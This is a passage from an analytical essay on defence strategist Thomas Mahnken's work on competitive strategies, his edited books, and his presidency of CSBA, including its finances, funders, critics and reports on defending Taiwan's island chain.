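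Bradford Lee, of the Naval War College, divides such strategies into four types. Mahnken uses the same ones in a later paper, *A Framework for Examining Long-Term Strategic Competition Between Major Powers* (Mahnken, 2017):

- **Denial** means convincing a rival's leaders that they cannot get what they want by force. Taiwan might do this by strengthening its defences against China.
- **Cost imposition** means making the rival's plans too expensive, or drawing it into spending on things that do little harm.
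- **Attacking a rival's strategy** means undermining its confidence in its preferred way of fighting. Mahnken's example is AirLand Battle, an American doctrine of the 1970s and 1980s that took advantage of the Soviet need to choreograph operations in advance.
- **Attacking a rival's political system** means exploiting divisions among its leaders.

The standard Cold War example of cost imposition is the bomber. Ekman's *Applying Cost Imposition Strategies against China* (2015) reports that in January 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave the cost to the Soviet Union as one reason for buying bombers. Soviet leaders were acutely afraid of air attack and fielded more than 10,000 surface-to-air missile systems, tens of thousands of anti-aircraft guns and at least 15 major types of aircraft, many of them interceptors with no other use. One estimate puts the cost of the missiles alone at $120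 billion. Foreign Policy's *CSBA Strategists Explain How a Weapon Can Help You Win* (2012) reported that three CSBA analysts thought the B-1 bomber had similarly pushed the Soviet military into air defence "at the expense of offensive capabilities".

The Soviet Union certainly bought the defences, but it is much less certain that it did so because of American strategy. It had suffered a devastating invasion in 1941 and faced American bombers from the start of the Cold War, so it would probably have spent heavily on air defence whatever McNamara intended. The $120 billion also means little without the American bill for the bombers, since by Mahnken's own test a strategy should cost the side that starts it little and its rival a lot.

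Haas (2014), reviewing *Competitive Strategies for the 21st Century*, has similar doubts about the larger claim that such strategies helped wear down the Soviet economy. He calls the causal links "somewhat tenuous", partly because the Cold War ended so soon after the Pentagon formally adopted the method. The Pentagon's Competitive Strategies Office closed in 1991. The method was supposed to exploit ingrained habits in the Soviet military, and Gordon Barrass, who tells part of this history in the book, blames its failure on similar habits in the American military.

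Ekman, an Air Force colonel who favours cost imposition, says it works only if planners correctly predict the rival's response. Such predictions are hard to make. Barry Watts argues in Mahnken's book that people have a limited ability to predict a strategy's effects, and another contributor, Jacqueline Newmyer Deal, expects Chinese leaders to hide how they make decisions.

A planner will struggle to impose costs on a rival deliberately if the specialists who contributed chapters cannot agree on whether the United States is imposing costs on China or the reverse. James Thomas and Evan Montgomery think China's spending on missiles and other weapons for keeping American forces at a distance works to America's advantage, because China cannot spend the same money on forces that could operate far from home. They want to encourage that spending. Michael Chase and Andrew Erickson worry that Chinese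 missiles could leave the United States on the losing side of an expensive arms race. China has since built aircraft carriers as well as the weapons meant to sink them, so its spending on those weapons has not kept it from building forces that can operate far from home.

Mahnken gives a partial answer in his 2017 paper. He expects rivals to respond in unexpected ways, and suggests planning in three moves: an action, the rival's response, and a counter-action that uses what the response revealed. A planner then needs only a rough idea of the response at the start. He told Brungardt Law's Lagniappe that he believes in "acting to gain information" when making decisions in general. This seems sensible for moves that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as an exercise or a change in where ships patrol. It is less useful for a bomber, which takes many years and a lot of money to develop before anyone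 can see how the rival will react.

The rival may also respond by becoming more hostile. Rosen himself raises the risk of provocation and escalation, according to Mishra's (2013) review of *Competitive Strategies for the 21st Century*. But Novak, reviewing the book for an Air Force journal, complains that Mahnken never really asks whether the approach could set off military build-ups and make a war more likely. Novak also finds the treatment of China too military, given how closely the two economies depend on each other. Some contributors insist that competing in this way would not hinder cooperation with China, which Haas, more bluntly, can explain only by dishonesty or "considerable naiveté".

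Mahnken wrote in 2017 that China and Russia had been competing with the United States for some time, and that Americans could choose only whether to compete consciously. He thought they were competing poorly, and compared their position to the 1950s, when the United States was still working out a long-term strategy for the Cold War. His point that the competition already exists answers people who would rather not compete at all, but it does not answer Novak, because an existing rivalry can still get worse.

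Mahnken also wrote *Cost-Imposing Strategies* (Mahnken, 2014), a short guide to one part of the subject, for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank.

### The later edited books

*Strategy in Asia* (2014) applies strategic studies to a region that the field's mostly European classics neglect. Its contributors consider Asia's geography and economics, and whether China, Japan and India have distinctive ways of war.

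*Arms Races in International Politics* (2016) compares military competitions from the late nineteenth century onwards, including the naval and land races before 1914 and the Cold War nuclear race. Its contributors, who are historians and political scientists, examine what drives such races and whether they lead to war. The book usefully complements *Competitive Strategies* by addressing the danger that Novak thought Mahnken had neglected.

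*The Gathering Pacific Storm* (2018) is about the contest between American and Chinese defence industries to develop new military technology. Mahnken edited it with Tai Ming Cheung, a specialist on Chinese defence innovation at the University of California, San Diego. The Minerva Initiative, which Mahnken had helped to set up, funded research on that subject at the university.

*Net Assessment and Military Strategy* (2020) collects essays on the history and future of net assessment. It came out the year after Marshall died.

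The edited collection *Learning the Lessons of Modern War* (2020) examines recent conflicts, mainly those in Iraq and Afghanistan, for evidence of what is changing in warfare and what is not. It also covers wars involving Russia, Israel and Colombia, and includes an account of the Iraq War from the perspective of Saddam Hussein's forces. The CSBA lists no later book.

### Journals and a textbook

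Mahnken has done much of his editing with Joseph Maiolo, a historian at King's College London. Together they edited the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, one of the main academic journals in the field. Mahnken seems to have still been an editor in 2020, but it is unclear when he started and whether or when he stopped. His CSBA biography does not mention the editorship.

The two men also compiled *Strategic Studies: A Reader*, a collection for teaching. Winkler (2009), in *Strategic Studies*, reports that they chose previously published essays on the theory and practice of strategy. The book is therefore better evidence of what they thought students should read than of Mahnken's own ideas.

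The 2026 masthead of the *Journal of Policy & Strategy*, which the National Institute for Public Policy publishes in Virginia, lists him on the editorial advisory board, alongside Eric Edelman. Other people edit the journal.

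## What has he done as president of CSBA since 2016?

When Mahnken took over CSBA in March 2016, he became responsible for raising money and managing other analysts as well as for his own writing. CSBA is small, with 24 people on its payroll during 2024.

### What CSBA does

CSBA's analysts study strategy, future warfare and defence budgets together, because a strategy the country cannot afford is of little use. According to CSBA's *Policy & Strategy*, they look 20 to 30 years ahead and use net assessment to find lasting advantages over rivals. They also run war games, hold courses for defence officials, congressional staff and journalists, and publish a yearly analysis of the US president's defence budget request.

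CSBA's best-known war games took place in the mid-2000s. Over several series, hundreds of officers and outside experts talked through possible conflicts, varying the forces and assumptions, and found American bases and ships in the western Pacific badly exposed to attack. CSBA credits these games with leading to AirSea Battle, a concept it published in 2010. Under this concept, the Air Force and Navy would first survive a Chinese attack, then blind the networks that guide China's missiles and attack the missile forces. If the war dragged on, they would blockade China from a distance. Such games can expose weaknesses that planners have overlooked, but they can't predict who would win because the results depend heavily on the organisers' assumptions.

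The budget exercises use the Strategic Choices Tool, a web-based program that CSBA developed after Congress limited spending in 2011. Participants add and cut forces and see how each choice affects the budget. A team that wants more submarines, for instance, might have to give up some fighter squadrons. CSBA thinks participants benefit mainly from what they learn by making these choices. It has since added Chinese and Russian forces to the program and run exercises with allied defence establishments in Europe.

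### Who founded it?

The political scientist Gordon Adams founded the Defense Budget Project in Washington in 1983 and directed it for ten years, according to the Wilson Center's *Gordon Adams*. In 1981 he had published a study of the "iron triangle", the close relationship between the Pentagon, Congress and the defence industry. The Project's early work examined the Reagan administration's military build-up.

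But when CSBA (2015) announced Mahnken's appointment, it called Andrew Krepinevich its founder and said he had been president "since its inception 22 years ago". That would date the founding to 1993, the year Adams left for the White House budget office. CSBA's current history describes Krepinevich "reconstituting" the Project as CSBA in 1995, which is also the year of formation on its tax returns. The simplest explanation is that Adams founded the original organisation, and Krepinevich took it over and turned it into CSBA. Krepinevich had worked in the Office of Net Assessment, and he added strategy and future warfare to the Project's work on budgets.

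### Appointment and management

CSBA announced on 4 December 2015 that Mahnken would succeed Krepinevich in March 2016. Mahnken says that CSBA "headhunted" him. Both men had worked for Andrew Marshall's office, so the board was not looking for a change of direction. According to CSBA's history, Mahnken took over in different circumstances, because by 2016 the center's analysts no longer had to persuade people that competition with China and Russia might return and could concentrate on how the United States should compete.

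Mahnken told Brungardt Law's Lagniappe that CSBA has a culture much like that of the Pentagon policy office he remembers, where managers exist to help talented people do their work. He thinks good people matter more than good procedures, and gives Ronald Reagan's National Security Council as an example. He calls it a "disaster area" as an organisation, but believes Reagan and the right advisers still produced a winning strategy against the Soviet Union. But members of the council's staff also ran the secret arms sales of the Iran-Contra affair, which better procedures might have stopped.

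Mahnken says that before he joined CSBA, he hadn't realized what an "information poor environment" Congress is. Members and their staffs receive plenty of material, but they reasonably suspect that most of it comes from people with an agenda. He sees CSBA's job as helping them make up their own minds, often about problems a year or five years away. Congress therefore has to believe that CSBA has no agenda of its own, so it matters how CSBA is funded.

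### Income, spending and funders

CSBA's latest available tax return, the IRS's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, shows income of $5.25 million and spending of $5.74 million. The figures for earlier years come from ProPublica's *Center For Strategic And Budgetary Assessments*, except for 2023 spending, which comes from the 2024 return and is slightly higher than ProPublica's figure.

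| Year | Income ($m) | Spending ($m) | Net assets at year end ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 9.4 |
| 2016 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| 2017 | 6.6 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| 2018 | 6.9 | 8.4 | 4.3 |
| 2019 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| 2020 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| 2021 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| 2022 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| 2023 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| 2024 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |

CSBA has used up nearly all its reserves under Mahnken. It ran deficits in seven of his first nine years, and its net assets at the end of 2024 would have covered about five weeks of spending. It was already running a deficit in 2015, the year before he took over. In 2016, when the leadership changed, CSBA paid Krepinevich and his departing vice president, James Thomas, a total of $1.8 million.

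CSBA cut its spending by more than a third between 2017 and 2020. Two of its best-paid analysts, Mark Gunzinger and Bryan Clark, left during that period. Mahnken's pay fell from about $596,000 in 2018 to $305,000 in 2020. In 2024 it was $413,000, plus $71,000 in other compensation.

The returns do not show how much each funder gave. CSBA publishes the names of more than 60 organisations that have supported it over the past five years, also without amounts. They include:

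- arms manufacturers such as Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX, General Atomics and BAE Systems
- newer technology companies and related bodies, including the Palantir Foundation and the drone-boat maker Saronic
- the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps, and several Pentagon offices, among them the Office of Net Assessment
- the defence ministries of Japan, Taiwan, Australia, Britain and Estonia
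- foundations such as Smith Richardson, Sarah Scaife and the Carnegie Corporation of New York

Barbara Humpton stepped down in July 2026 after seven years as chair of CSBA's board (CSBA, 2026). Phil Davidson, a retired admiral who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific from 2018 to 2021, succeeded her after four years on the board. Anita Antenucci, an investment banker who knows the defence technology business, became vice chair.

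### Critics of the funding

Common Dreams' *Bloomberg's Armsmaker-Funded Columnist Wants You to Know Military Spending Is Woke* (2019) made the harshest published criticism, calling CSBA "just a lobbying entity for the weapons industry". This is wrong as a legal description, at least for 2024, when CSBA reported no lobbying on its tax return. The writer's real complaint was that companies and governments with an interest in a large defence budget paid for almost all of CSBA's work.

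The criticism became more specific when Mahnken joined the commission on the 2022 National Defense Strategy. Responsible Statecraft's *Foxes watching the hen house?* (2023) reported that six of the eight commissioners had financial ties to government or defence contractors, and listed nine of CSBA's corporate funders. CSBA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. A spokesperson for the Senate Armed Services Committee replied that the commissioners had long records of ethical public service and had agreed to follow government ethics rules.

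Besides Mahnken, the commission's members included Jack Keane, who sits on CSBA's board, and Eric Edelman, who has co-written several of its reports. Their agreement with Mahnken therefore gives his views less independent support than the unanimous report might suggest.

In *Who's funding DC's pro-war think tanks?*, Vlahos (2025) objected to a *Foreign Affairs* article in which Mahnken urged the United States to help arm its allies. The magazine did not tell readers that some of those allies fund CSBA. She named Japan, Taiwan, Australia, Britain, Poland and Germany. CSBA's current list of funders supports most of this, although the only Polish funder is a research institute and there is no German one. CSBA does not appear to have replied. Vlahos works for the Quincy Institute, which publishes *Responsible Statecraft* and campaigns against what it considers an overly militarised foreign policy,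 so the two most detailed criticisms come from the same side of the debate.

CSBA is more open about its donors than many of its competitors. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* found that 18 of 50 prominent American think tanks disclosed almost nothing about theirs. But without knowing how much each donor gives, outsiders can't tell whether CSBA could afford to lose its largest funder. With so little in reserve, it would probably struggle.

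None of the critics shows that a funder changed one of Mahnken's conclusions. He was warning about China in the late 1990s, long before CSBA paid him, so the money is unlikely to be the source of his opinions. It may still help explain why opinions like his get so much attention in Washington. He could easily have disclosed the funders alongside the *Foreign Affairs* article.

### Defending the island chain

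*Tightening the Chain* (2019), which Mahnken wrote with Travis Sharp and two other colleagues, deals with the danger of a fait accompli. China might seize Taiwan, for example, before American forces could arrive in strength. The United States would then have to accept the result or fight a much harder war to reverse it.

Mahnken and his colleagues proposed an "Inside-Out" defence. It would station forces armed with precision missiles in advance along the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. These "inside" forces would be within range of Chinese missiles, but they could attack Chinese ships and aircraft from the start of a war, with support from air and naval forces farther away. The aim is to deter China's leaders by making them doubt that they could win quickly. This is a strategy of denial, as Mahnken uses the term in his work on competitive strategy.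 It also uses missiles against China in the way China uses them against its opponents.

The main objection, which CSBA's earlier research suggests, is that the United States has few bases in the region and must send supplies across thousands of miles of ocean to places that China can easily attack. Small missile units that keep moving are harder to hit than an air base, but they still run out of missiles. The plan also needs the consent of Japan and the Philippines, which might hesitate to accept weapons that would make them targets.

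CSBA claims that the concept influenced Marine Corps thinking, teaching at one of the Corps's schools and a manual on operating from temporary island bases. But CSBA dates the manual to 2019, the same year as the report, so the Marines may well have already been developing similar ideas. The claim needs support from the Marines' own documents.

### Watching as a deterrent

In *Deterrence by Detection* (2020), Mahnken, Sharp and another colleague argued that China and Russia are less likely to attack or bully their neighbours if they know that someone is watching. They proposed using drones and other sensors to monitor important areas constantly and in real time. An aggressor would lose the advantage of surprise. It would also find it harder to deny what it had done, which matters most for coercion that stops short of war. In 2021, Mahnken and three colleagues published a report on how to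 carry out the idea.

China built artificial islands in the South China Sea in full view of satellites. In the winter of 2021–22, Western governments watched Russian troops gather around Ukraine and repeatedly warned of an invasion, but Vladimir Putin invaded anyway. Both cases suggest that exposure deters aggressors only when they fear what others will do about it. A supporter could reply that the warnings helped Ukraine's friends respond quickly and together, which is a real benefit but different from deterrence.

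CSBA says elements of the idea later appeared in a naval concept for forces operating close to an enemy, in the US Navy's 2022 Navigation Plan, and in a maritime surveillance partnership announced the same year by Australia, India, Japan and the United States. Here too, the similarities do not prove that the idea influenced these efforts, since governments were already using drones and satellites to watch the sea before 2020. Mahnken's argument did give them a clearer reason to share what they saw.

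### Political warfare and war in three theatres

Mahnken's work at CSBA also covers political warfare. In *Countering Comprehensive Coercion* (2018), he, Ross Babbage and Toshi Yoshihara examined how China and Russia suppress dissent, manipulate public debate and distract their rivals. They wanted democracies to reduce their own vulnerabilities and take more active countermeasures. Mahnken and Yoshihara discussed this "authoritarian political warfare" on a Carnegie Council podcast that October.

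In "A Three-Theater Defense Strategy" (2024), the *Foreign Affairs* article that Vlahos criticised, Mahnken wrote about preparing for war in Asia, Europe and the Middle East. The commission on the 2022 strategy took a similar position. Mahnken also argued that because the United States is NATO's main security provider, it has to meet its allies' needs for weapons as well as its own, and that companies will produce more only if the government gives them "steady demand".

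Vlahos reads this as a call to expand America's military presence abroad and send more weapons overseas, to the benefit of the companies that fund CSBA. They would certainly benefit, but that doesn't make the economic argument wrong. A more serious problem is that guaranteed orders commit public money for years, even if the threat changes or the weapon turns out to be the wrong one.

In his interview with Brungardt Law's Lagniappe, Mahnken responded to a broader suspicion that Americans go looking for enemies. He thinks they usually notice threats too late. As examples, he said that the country did too little about al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001, and that several administrations tried in good faith to build a constructive relationship with Putin's Russia. In his view, a country is always either at war or in "an interwar period of undetermined duration", and failing to prepare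 makes war more likely. His examples are fair but selective, because he left out Iraq, which turned out not to have the weapons of mass destruction that the US government said it had.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

In *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, Mahnken (2025) described artificial intelligence as a long-term competition whose course is very hard to predict. He told the House committee that American innovation depends on private enterprise, while China is a "fast follower" that absorbs and improves other countries' inventions. He expected the Communist Party to use AI to tighten its control over society, and the Chinese military, which treats war as a science, to use it to find the "optimum" solution to a commander's problem. Americans see war as more of an art and put people at its centre, which he thought also made them cautious about new technology.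 He thought the United States could fall behind if it let its fears slow its own development of AI, or if it carelessly let China take its inventions and data. He wanted the government to protect data better and to create strong demand for AI in areas vital to security and the economy. He accepted that some regulation was necessary but did not address the harder question of which rules would be worth the delay.

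In the podcast interview, apparently recorded in November 2025, he said the Pentagon was losing expertise on foreign regions and new technologies through hiring freezes, government shutdowns and retirements. Rebuilding it could take years or even decades. He also complained that too many officials don't understand supply and demand, and that many technology start-ups don't understand how the government buys things. He favours at least a partial separation of the American and Chinese economies, which he notes both sides have already begun.

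CSBA's recent research, mostly by other authors, addresses some of the same problems. Tyler Hacker analysed how alternating booms and busts in weapons orders have contributed to munitions shortages. Thane Clare argued that the director of Golden Dome, a planned missile shield for the United States, needs authority over the whole programme. Greg Malandrino wrote that in a war with China, the Air Force would need its new combat drones for defence as well as attack.
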